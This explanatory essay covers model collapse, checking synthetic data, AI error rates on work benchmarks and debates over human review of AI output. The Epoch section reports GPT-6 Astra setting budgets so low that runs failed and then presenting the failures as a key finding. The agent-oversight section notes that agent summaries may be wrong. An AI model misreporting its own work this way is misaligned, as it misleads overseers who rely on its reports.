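Avoiding collapse is also much easier than being accurate. Suppose that half of all customers really pay on time. With one outside customer per round, the formula makes every share between 0% and 100% equally likely in the long run. A model that has wandered to 5% is badly wrong, but it has not collapsed, because it can still find its way back. More outside data narrows the range:

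| Outside customers per round | Typical distance from the true 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29 percentage points |
| 10 | 11 points |
| 100 | 3.5 points |

Rare cases need even more outside data. If each retraining includes one outside data point, an invoice form with a true frequency of 1 in 1,000 would arrive that way only about once in a thousand retrainings. With 1,000 generated invoices in each round, the form would usually disappear again within ten rounds.

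Developers can sometimes also prevent collapse by building a prior, an assumption about which settings are plausible, into training. But without outside data, the model's long-run behaviour depends only on the prior, so it eventually forgets what it learned from the original data. Jangjoo and colleagues also warn that large neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than their theory assumes and operate in a very different regime. Their result shows that a small outside influence can matter a great deal over many rounds, but developers cannot use it to determine how much they need.

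### How much outside data accuracy requires

In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) want the model to avoid collapse and also stay close to a stable point, which lies near the human distribution when there is enough human data. They conclude that this takes more human data than earlier work implied, and that the amount grows with the number of different outputs the model can produce.

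The difference comes from how they measure distance. Suppose a model has 10,000 possible outputs. One version uses only the first half of the list and another uses only the second half, each giving equal probability to every output it uses. The two versions share no outputs, yet the straight-line distance between their lists of probabilities is 2/√10,000, or 0.02, and it shrinks as the list grows. A guarantee that the model stays within 0.02 of the target would therefore mean very little. Marchi and colleagues use the Fisher–Rao distance, which stays at its maximum for two such versions however long the list is.

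Without further knowledge of the distribution, their method guarantees an error that falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of possible outputs, if the ratio of human to synthetic data grows slightly faster than n^2.5. For 100 outputs, n^2.5 is already 100,000. No developer could supply human data on that scale for a language model. However, the theorem shows that this ratio is sufficient, not that a model with a lower one must fail. The proof also allows for training error in every round, which Jangjoo and colleagues leave out.

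"Human data" in this paper means any data from a fixed external distribution, so a weather station's readings would qualify. The result therefore supports having a large supply of outside information, but provides little evidence about whether people have to write it.

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, reach a more optimistic result for accumulation. They prove that repeated maximum likelihood fitting can stay consistent, meaning that the model approaches the truth as each round's sample grows, even as the real share of the data approaches zero. This holds if the model's probabilities change smoothly with its settings and the data contains enough information to determine those settings. The sample per round needs to grow only very slowly with the number of rounds.

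They also construct models for which accumulation fails. In one family, the first model approximates the real data very well, but the second has a substantial chance of being far off, even though the original data is still in the training set. These examples are artificial, but they refute the claim that keeping the old data is always enough.

A model's position in the chain also affects whether it collapses. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In its example, one model trains entirely on another's output and does not collapse, because the model supplying the data learns only from stable sources. In this analysis, collapse results from direct or indirect contact with an unstable source, not from synthetic data itself.

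### Generate, test and keep what passes

An archive or a supply of new measurements can keep a model from drifting away. To improve a model, developers more often have it generate many answers, test each one, and use only those that pass in the next round of training. For example, a model might write 50 versions of the invoice function, and the company could run each on a hundred real invoices with known dates. The versions that get every date right become training examples. Although the model wrote all of them, selecting among them adds information that it did not have.

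Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, measured how often such a test could find a correct answer. They trained a model on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that summarise how a matrix stretches space. When the model gave one answer per problem, 20.2% were correct to within 1%. When it gave 50 candidates, at least one was correct in 60.4% of cases. But when it chose among those 50 by its own estimate of their probability, accuracy was only 19.2%, so it often failed to select a correct answer it had produced.

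The paper also works out how good a test has to be. Suppose a model labels items as one of two kinds and gets a share p of them wrong. The test keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Of all the labels, a share (1 − p)φ is correct and kept, and a share pψ is wrong and kept. The correct ones are in the majority when

p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

If a model is wrong 60% of the time and a test keeps 90% of its correct labels and 30% of its wrong ones, the limit on the model's error rate is 75%, so the test is good enough. Without a test, the limit would be 50%. Out of 1,000 labels, the test keeps 360 correct and 180 wrong. With unlimited data, a new model trained on this mixture would become perfectly accurate, although a third of its examples are wrong. If the first model's error rate were above the limit, the new model would learn the opposite of the truth.

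The sudden switch from perfect to useless depends on having only two labels and unlimited data. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) also object in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that the analysis treats synthetic errors as noise in the labels, whereas a real model's errors have more structure. The American date convention, for example, produces the same mistake on every affected invoice.

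Feng and colleagues also tried the method on news summaries. Training on a language model's unfiltered summaries produced a model worse than the original, but training on a selection of them could produce a better one, even when the selection was imperfect.

### Why a stricter test can give worse results

Sheen and Zhou (2026) show in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* that a stricter test does not always produce a better model, even when the test measures errors exactly. Their test accepts a numerical answer if it lies within a tolerance δ of the truth.

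Suppose a model predicts that one group of customers will pay in 24 days, when the true figure is 30, and the test accepts errors of up to one day. If the model's answers hardly vary, every answer for this group fails. Most answers that pass are for customers whose payment times the model already predicts well, so training on them changes little. If the answers vary more, a few for this group will pass by chance, and the next model will learn from them. Too much variation is also harmful because it makes the generated answers noisy.

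A stricter test also has a drawback, since fewer answers pass it. When Sheen and Zhou updated only part of a model, tightening the test first reduced the error and then increased it. They found the same pattern in an experiment on judging how similar two sentences are, whether they updated some or all of the prediction model's coefficients. The test in that experiment compared each generated score with a human rating, so it still relied on human judgement.

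Their strongest result in favour of machine-generated data is that the contribution of the model's original error shrinks by at least a fixed percentage in every round, provided that the tolerance is small enough compared with the variation in the answers and enough of them pass. The remaining error comes from sampling, and a larger batch reduces it. An exact test can remove most of the first model's error, whereas accumulation alone could only stop it from growing much. This requires no new human answers beyond those needed for the test itself.

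### What happens when the test is biased

Most tests are less reliable than the one Sheen and Zhou assume. Yi and colleagues conclude that repeated training moves the model towards whatever the checker, which may be a person or a program, treats as true, even when the checker is wrong.

Suppose customers take 30 days to pay, the model's first estimate is 24, and the checker's estimate is 33. The checker rejects answers that are too far from 33, so each round of training raises the model's estimate. The estimate improves until it reaches 30, then gets steadily worse as it approaches 33. A developer who stopped measuring after the first few rounds would see only the improvement.

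Each round of filtering makes the estimate less noisy but introduces the checker's bias, and early on the reduction in noise can outweigh the bias. In the theory of Yi and colleagues, a stricter checker changes how fast the model approaches 33 but not where it ends up, and the model reaches the truth only if the checker is unbiased.

The early gains can nevertheless be large. The team trained a model to generate handwritten digits from just 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on its own filtered output. The final digits looked about as sharp as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images degraded badly. A developer with little real data and a good checker might reasonably accept some bias for gains like these.

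*Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes the effect as moving collapse to a new place, because the training data comes to resemble what the checker favors. The paper still counts this as progress, because developers can estimate a checker's error by testing it on difficult held-out cases and use that estimate to bound how far it can mislead the model.

A checker can also be accurate about everything it has seen and still be too narrow. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) considers organisations that each hold a small amount of data and cannot share it. If one of them filters synthetic data against its own records, the filtered data reflects those records and misses the variety found elsewhere. For example, a French accounts department might reject every correct invoice from Japan. The paper proposes a common reference that lets several organisations score the data together,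 and reports much less model collapse when they use it.

### Games and proofs

The second view is most convincing in the few fields that have tests with hardly any bias. Board games provided the early examples. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without any human games by playing against itself, starting with random moves. The rules of Go determined who had won, and the program trained on the results and on the moves that its search through possible continuations had favoured. The improved version then played the next games. After three days, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

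All the training games came from the program, so in one sense this was a closed loop, but the rules of the game determined each result. If the program overrated a position, it lost from there, and training on that loss corrected the next version.

Self-play also has a weakness that an exact test does not remove, because a test can correct only the mistakes that come up while it is running. In 2023 an amateur player repeatedly beat KataGo, a leading Go program trained through self-play, with a tactic that a computer search for the program's weaknesses had found. The rules had scored every training game correctly, but those games had not prepared KataGo for this kind of attack.

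Mathematics has a similarly precise test that covers a much wider field. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. It applies the same rules whether a professor or a machine wrote the proof. Developers can therefore train a model on accepted proofs without anyone reading them first.

By 2026 AI systems were producing new mathematics faster than people could review it. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, had computer-checkable proof code, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* on the mathematics blog Xena Project (November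 2026). Confidence in the other 400 or so depends on people reading the argument or translating it into code later.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). A sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus, is easy to miss in a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, but it would normally make a later step fail in a complete formal proof. If the error were in the theorem statement itself, however, Lean could correctly verify a proof of the wrong claim, so somebody has to compare the formal statement with the manuscript's claim.

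Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low number, but it counts only the errors found within a day. The proof code is better evidence because it shows that machines can produce many new and correct results without a human expert checking each proof line by line. The second view predicts this for a field with an exact test.

### Work that no exact test covers

Software lies between mathematics and ordinary office work. Feng and colleagues mention compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run, as natural checkers. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language, but it would accept the invoice function, which breaks none of them. The error would show up only if someone thought to check the function against real French invoices.

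Much other work has no such test. Yi and colleagues note that many important areas of training lack a reliable way to score answers, and that a single number for the quality of an image or a piece of open-ended writing is inherently subjective. A program can verify that a legal memo cites cases that exist, but not that it gives sensible advice. A company can learn whether a business plan worked, but only years later and only for the plan it tried. Developers can use a second AI model as the judge, but its mistakes may not be independent of the first model's.

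When only part of a job has an exact test, training favours that part. A model that is rewarded when the cases it cites exist will learn to cite real cases, whether or not they support the argument. Therefore, even when a program does all the checking, people still choose which problems the model works on, what counts as a correct answer and which examples go into the test. The hundred invoices used to test the invoice function are useful only if somebody includes an ambiguous date such as 03/04/2026 and knows that the customer meant 3 April.

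## The view that people must review the work and answer for it

Besides choosing test cases, someone who knows that the customer meant 3 April can read the finished function, send it back, and take the blame if they approve it and it turns out to be wrong. There are four arguments for requiring such a person, which concern errors, responsibility, understanding and skill. People often treat them as one, but they call for different kinds of involvement, and they would not all be equally affected if machines came to make fewer errors than people do.

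### AI work still contains errors

The most familiar argument is that AI systems make enough mistakes that someone has to check their work. The strength of this argument depends on current error rates, which have changed quickly.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients once paid professionals to do. Human judges decide whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, with 240 projects, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 still fell short on nearly 59% of projects. A client cannot tell from the average which projects fell short, so somebody has to review all of them.

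Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work and grades the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 65% and Fable 5.2 at 82%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

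The points a model loses can be for the most important part of a task. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader unfamiliar with such experiments might have taken this for an interesting result. However, Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the average down, so the scores do not measure how much of Epoch's work as a whole still needs checking.

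Omissions are especially hard to spot, because everything on the page may be correct. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from a company that sells training data and expert labour to AI developers, includes the case of Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. To get a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would meet this requirement, but did not mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027. If the sale fell through and she was slow to find another buyer, she could lose the tax break.

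A model can score well on average and still be unreliable, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The team also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 85.8%.

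If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would give 16 correct answers in a row about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The real figure is higher because the errors cluster on certain questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A reviewer who knows where a model tends to fail can concentrate on that kind of work. Models fail less often at easy tasks in general than they did on this exam, because the team kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong in trials.

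Working alone with pen and paper, people answered 90.8% of the 136 original questions correctly, even though Kelly and colleagues had dropped every question that fewer than three in four people could answer. The best models already seem to make fewer errors per try than one person does, although the team chose questions that were easy for people and awkward for machines. This comparison is rough because the models' scores also cover the variants.

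Would the argument survive if that became true of most work? Suppose a share p of a machine's outputs is wrong. A reviewer finds and fixes a share r of the wrong ones, which is the catch rate, but also spoils a share f of the correct ones by "fixing" something that was fine. The error rate after review is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f.

A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs cuts an error rate of 20% to 9.6%, and one of 5% to 3.9%. But if the machine is wrong only 2% of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 2.8%. Review breaks even when the machine's error rate is f/(r + f), where r is the share of errors caught and f is the share of correct outputs spoiled. For this reviewer, that is 3.2%.

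The formula does not include how often the reviewer would make mistakes doing the job alone. A reviewer who would make mistakes in 10% of such functions can still improve the work of a machine that makes them in 5%, because spotting another's error is a different task from avoiding one's own. So the argument can hold even when the machine makes fewer mistakes than people, but it eventually fails if the machine keeps improving and reviewers do not. It fails sooner where errors do little harm and a reviewer's time is expensive.

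### Somebody has to answer for the result

A court can question a person, fine them or order them to pay compensation, and a professional body can take away their licence. None of this works on a model, which has no money and no career. On this argument, a person has to answer for AI work because anyone harmed by it is owed an explanation and a remedy, however rarely harm occurs.

An early example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury claim against an airline, heard in New York. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer, used ChatGPT for research, and it gave him court decisions that did not exist. He checked one of them by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading the cases. Judge Kevin Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.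 He imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, partly because they had stood by the decisions after the court questioned them.

That same year Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers in his court to file a certificate attesting either that generative AI would draft no part of their filings or that a human would check any AI-drafted language against print reporters or traditional legal databases. One of his reasons, apart from accuracy, was that lawyers swear an oath to uphold the law and represent their clients faithfully, while a program has no allegiance to anyone.

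The European Union's AI Act contains a broader rule for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. It asks that the overseer be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
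- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

In Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch, Article 14 mostly describes a switch. The overseer must be able to step in, but the system need not wait for approval each time. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database. For these systems, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exemptions for some police and border work.

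The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. In December 2026, companies were preparing for Article 14 but did not yet have to comply with it.

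The AI Act's fines for breaking these rules fall on organisations, not individual employees. They can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The argument from responsibility shows that somebody must answer for the work, but a company can do that without anyone having reviewed the particular output. When OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts over a sign error, it took responsibility as a company. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, goes further by letting a person injured by a defective product claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless.

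Defenders of individual review can reply that a company's liability comes too late and is spread across too many people. A fine three years later may not change what a busy employee does today, but having to sign for the work might. A named reviewer can also explain why they thought the work was good enough, which helps the person harmed and the next reviewer. But individual review works only if the reviewer had the time, information and authority to reach a judgement. If a company gives a reviewer forty seconds per case and then blames them for a mistake, it punishes someone without making the work safer.

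Even if a machine made fewer errors than people, somebody would still need to answer for its work, because anyone it harmed would have the same claim as before. But the reviewer's position would be harder. Suppose a tax adviser works with a system that is right more often than she is. If she overrides it and is wrong, her client will ask why she ignored the more accurate system. If she accepts its answer and it is wrong, she can say that she followed the most reliable source available. She would therefore have a strong incentive to sign. It would then make more sense to hold responsible the people who chose the system and decided what to use it for, because they still have a real decision to make.

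### A correct result that nobody understands

Some work has a purpose beyond its result. A student's essay is supposed to teach the student something, and an essay from a chatbot doesn't do that, however good it is. On 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a similar argument about research in a declaration. One of them, Terence Tao, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

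The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A famous problem used to be a landmark because nobody could solve it without new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook, and a few eventually became tools that everybody uses. If a machine solves the problem directly, a company can announce the solution and move on to the next problem before any of this happens. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false statements could "destroy fertile ground", and that ideas from AI will never come fully alive unless people are willing to develop them and pass them on.

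The argument has two steps. The first is that a solution used to be good evidence that somebody had understood something new, and because of AI it no longer is. This is hard to dispute, given that OpenAI put out 722 manuscripts in a single release. The second step is that understanding was always the goal, and mathematicians disagree about this.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. But in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum between mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand and those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He counts himself among the problem-solvers, for whom a solution has value of its own, and he does not want to tell them that their temperament is wrong.

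Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) presents stronger objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians have long relied on theorems they have not fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen calls understanding, in some sense, a luxury, and sees value in useful truths whether or not anyone grasps them. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks universities are badly placed to complain, because they spent decades judging people by how many papers they published and should not be surprised that machines now excel at producing them.

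Gowers's own story is nevertheless good evidence for the medallists. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about sums of powers. He failed, but he discovered for himself how sequences of differences behave, and understood the topic much better when he later met it in class. By contrast, Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to turn the known proof of the same theorem into a form that a computer can check, according to Anthropic. This makes the result more certain, but nobody necessarily learns any mathematics from it. The economist Joshua Gans is less troubled by this kind of loss. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, Gans (2026) compares it to the decline of browsing in libraries, where people looking for one book used to come across a better one nearby. Online search ended that habit, and Gans himself has not been to a library for decades.

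How far the argument extends depends on what the work is for. A patient wants the right dose and does not need to know why it is right. Most companies want invoice software that works and do not need to understand it until the tax authority changes the format and somebody has to modify a function that nobody at the company understands. In such cases, understanding matters as a means, and its value depends on how often people will need to change or repair the work.

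This argument holds even if accuracy improves, and may become stronger, since people have less reason to study work they can safely rely on. But it is a poor argument for requiring people to review the work, because a mathematician can study a machine's proof after a proof checker has accepted it, without having any power to approve or reject it. It is a better argument for giving people time to study the work and credit for doing so. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving new "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that mathematicians have traditionally earned by proving open problems.

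### Keeping the skill to step in

The argument about skill long predates generative AI. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about operators in industrial plants such as chemical plants and steel mills. Designers automated these plants because they considered people unreliable, but left operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators' remaining job was to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

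Bainbridge saw that this arrangement undermines itself. Operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than before, but years of watching a screen have given them little practice. She also noticed that the first automated plants had a temporary advantage, because their operators had once run the process by hand and still drew on that experience. The next generation would never have that experience, so they would never acquire the skill that the first operators were at risk of losing.

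Her argument can be set out as five premises:

| Premise | Kind of claim | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The system sometimes fails in ways its designers did not foresee | Empirical | A long record without such failures |
| A person must take over when it fails | A choice by designers or lawmakers | A system that can safely stop and wait |
| Those failures are harder to handle than everyday cases | Empirical | Failures that most people find easy to put right |
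| People keep the necessary skill only through practice | Empirical | Skills that last, or training that replaces daily practice |
| Automation removes that practice | Empirical, and dependent on how employers organise the work | Staff who still do part of the job themselves |

If all five premises hold, the person is least prepared when they are most needed. Studies of deskilling can test the premises about practice. The premise about difficulty has become less secure since 1983. A chemical plant's control system then handled routine conditions and failed in unusual ones, but today's models can prove difficult theorems and still miscount mugs. Catching such a simple mistake takes attention more than rare expertise. GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its own failed runs is closer to what Bainbridge had in mind, because a reviewer needs experience of running experiments to notice it.

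Bainbridge also cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep close watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She pointed out that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the person checking them has an impossible task and can at best judge whether they look acceptable overall.

A better machine strengthens this argument more clearly than the other three. Suppose a programmer handles 1,000 functions a year with an AI assistant. If 5% have serious faults, she deals with 50 a year and stays in practice. If 0.1% do, she sees only one and gets little practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

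But this does not show that the better assistant makes things worse overall. If the programmer stays in practice with the weaker assistant and misses 10% of its faults, five a year get through. If she gets so out of practice with the better one that she misses 90%, only about one a year gets through. The total harm rises only if that one fault does more damage than the five would have, which is possible in a power station or a hospital and unlikely in an invoicing department. An employer therefore has to consider the worst failure as well as the average.

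Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. A simulator can reproduce only faults that somebody has thought of, so she also wanted operators to learn general strategies for dealing with the unexpected. At the company with the invoice function, programmers might practise by writing some date-handling code each month without the assistant, even though the assistant would be faster and quite possibly more accurate.

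## The view that human review is often a formality

A programmer who writes date-handling code every month may still approve the faulty invoice function after a glance, because nine other requests are waiting. Critics of human oversight think much real review looks like this. They accept that AI work contains errors and that somebody should be responsible for it, but they object that a rule requiring a human reviewer can leave the errors in place while making everyone feel safer.

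### What oversight rules ask of people

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes this case in detail. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on algorithms that public bodies use, such as the risk scores that American judges consult before deciding whether to release a defendant. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

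A ban on solely automated decisions is the easiest to get around, because an agency can comply by having an employee click "approve". It also doesn't cover the many controversial systems in which a person already makes the final decision.

Giving officials discretion helps only if they know when to disagree with the algorithm. Green cites research in which people followed bad algorithmic advice and rejected good advice. London police reviewing matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, frequently to detain people the tool recommended releasing, and they have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Some of those detentions may be right, but the racial gap is hard to explain as judges correcting the tool's errors.

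The documents that require meaningful oversight never define it precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to override the system, understand how it works and weigh all other relevant factors. Green argues that being able to override the system is little use if people do it badly, and that explanations can increase trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. Experiments also suggest that seeing a risk score makes people give risk more weight than other considerations, often without realising it.

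Some of his evidence suggests that human review can work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that helps them decide which families to investigate. Most of the research concerns scores and predictions, which a reviewer often cannot test immediately. A programmer can run the invoice function and see what it does, so how often reviewers catch errors in risk scores may be a poor guide to how often they catch errors in code.

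### How a weak check can protect a bad system

Green's second argument is that ineffective oversight does harm of its own by helping flawed systems win approval. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing. COMPAS is a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court required a written warning about the tool's weaknesses and said that the score must not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

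This reasoning contradicts itself. There is no point in using the score unless it changes some sentences, and if it does, the court needed to decide whether it was accurate and fair enough to do so. Relying on the judge's discretion let the court avoid that question.

Green thinks that an agency whose system needs constant correction should improve it or stop using it, though some regulators treat frequent overrides as a sign that oversight is working. Overrides are also a poor measure of reviewers' effort. If a tool is right 99% of the time, an excellent reviewer will agree with it in about 99% of cases, and that record would be hard to tell apart from the record of someone who approves everything without looking.

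Officials can also change how they describe a system to suit the situation. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it. Examples like this show officials using the promise of human review to defend their systems, but not that the agencies would have abandoned the systems without that promise.

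### The nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines what happens to the human reviewer when an automated system fails. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation.

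In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the plane's nose when they should have lowered it. At one point the angle was so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on this model, but not yet on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots.

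The certification rules that Elish describes also shift blame to the pilot. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. A failure during the handover is therefore the pilot's by definition, even though research has long shown that people are bad at taking over suddenly. Elish credits automation with making air travel much safer and does not oppose it.

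Her other main example from transport is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software misidentified the woman, who was crossing the road with her bicycle. Uber's system had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Police had found that she was streaming a television show, so she was partly to blame, but Uber had assigned her to watch a car that usually drove itself, which few people can do attentively for hours.

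The operator is not always blamed for a machine's failure. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while the display indicated that no dose had been delivered. Newspapers blamed the computer, partly because the story became public only after months of investigation had pointed to the manufacturer. Elish chose her cases to explain a concept, so they cannot show how often operators are blamed, but they suggest that it is most likely when an accident is sudden and public and the operator could see that something was wrong.

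An approval system for AI work creates a record that can be used to blame the reviewer. If the invoice function causes losses, the project's history shows who approved it and when, but not that a manager expected fifty approvals a day. Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had said the system was wrong about 96% of the time.

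### When the machine's output is already the decision

European law offers one way to look past a formal human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the EU's highest court had never interpreted this article before a case about credit scores reached it.

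*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU ruling usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked for details, SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

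The Court disagreed. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score is low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would not have to explain a decision it had not officially made, and the bank could not explain the decision because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

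The Court found that a decision had been made before the bank's refusal, at the point where the outcome was largely settled. It did not rule that the refusal itself was automated, or say how carefully a bank employee must consider an application. The same reasoning could apply to software that ranks job applicants, if managers nearly always follow the ranking. It would not apply to the invoice function, because Article 22 covers only decisions about individuals that are based on their personal data.

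The judgment also leaves open how much a score must influence a decision before the rule applies. Following the score in "almost all cases" is enough, but a bank that followed it 70% of the time might or might not be covered. Automated decisions also remain lawful if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, subject to safeguards that include a right to human intervention. The legal remedy for missing human judgement is therefore partly more human review, which Green considers weak because people must request it after the harm has occurred. The rules may also change, since EU governments agreed a position on simplifying data protection law in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

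### Why agents are harder to oversee

Overseeing an AI agent can involve more than checking a single number, such as a credit score. The agent may read a whole project, draw up a plan, edit fifteen files, run some tests and report that it has finished. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of such agents hinders the people who are supposed to oversee them.

The person who gives an AI agent a task usually also has to supervise it, judging whether each step is safe while trying to get their own job done. Plans, commands and intermediate results appear faster than anyone can read them, and parts of the system exchange information that the user never sees. The agent's summary of its work may be wrong. Frequent requests for permission lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving.

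Reviewers cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A reviewer taking either shortcut would approve the invoice function, because the plan included "read the dates" and the test passed.

The paper also applies Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to AI agents, because people who delegate a task spend less time looking for evidence, comparing explanations and learning about the subject. It sums this up as "oversight degrades the overseer".

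The slogan is somewhat stronger than the evidence for it. The paper argues for a position and reports no new experiment, and much of the research it cites concerns people who use AI to write, learn or make decisions. Supervising an agent is a different activity, although with today's agents the same person often does both.

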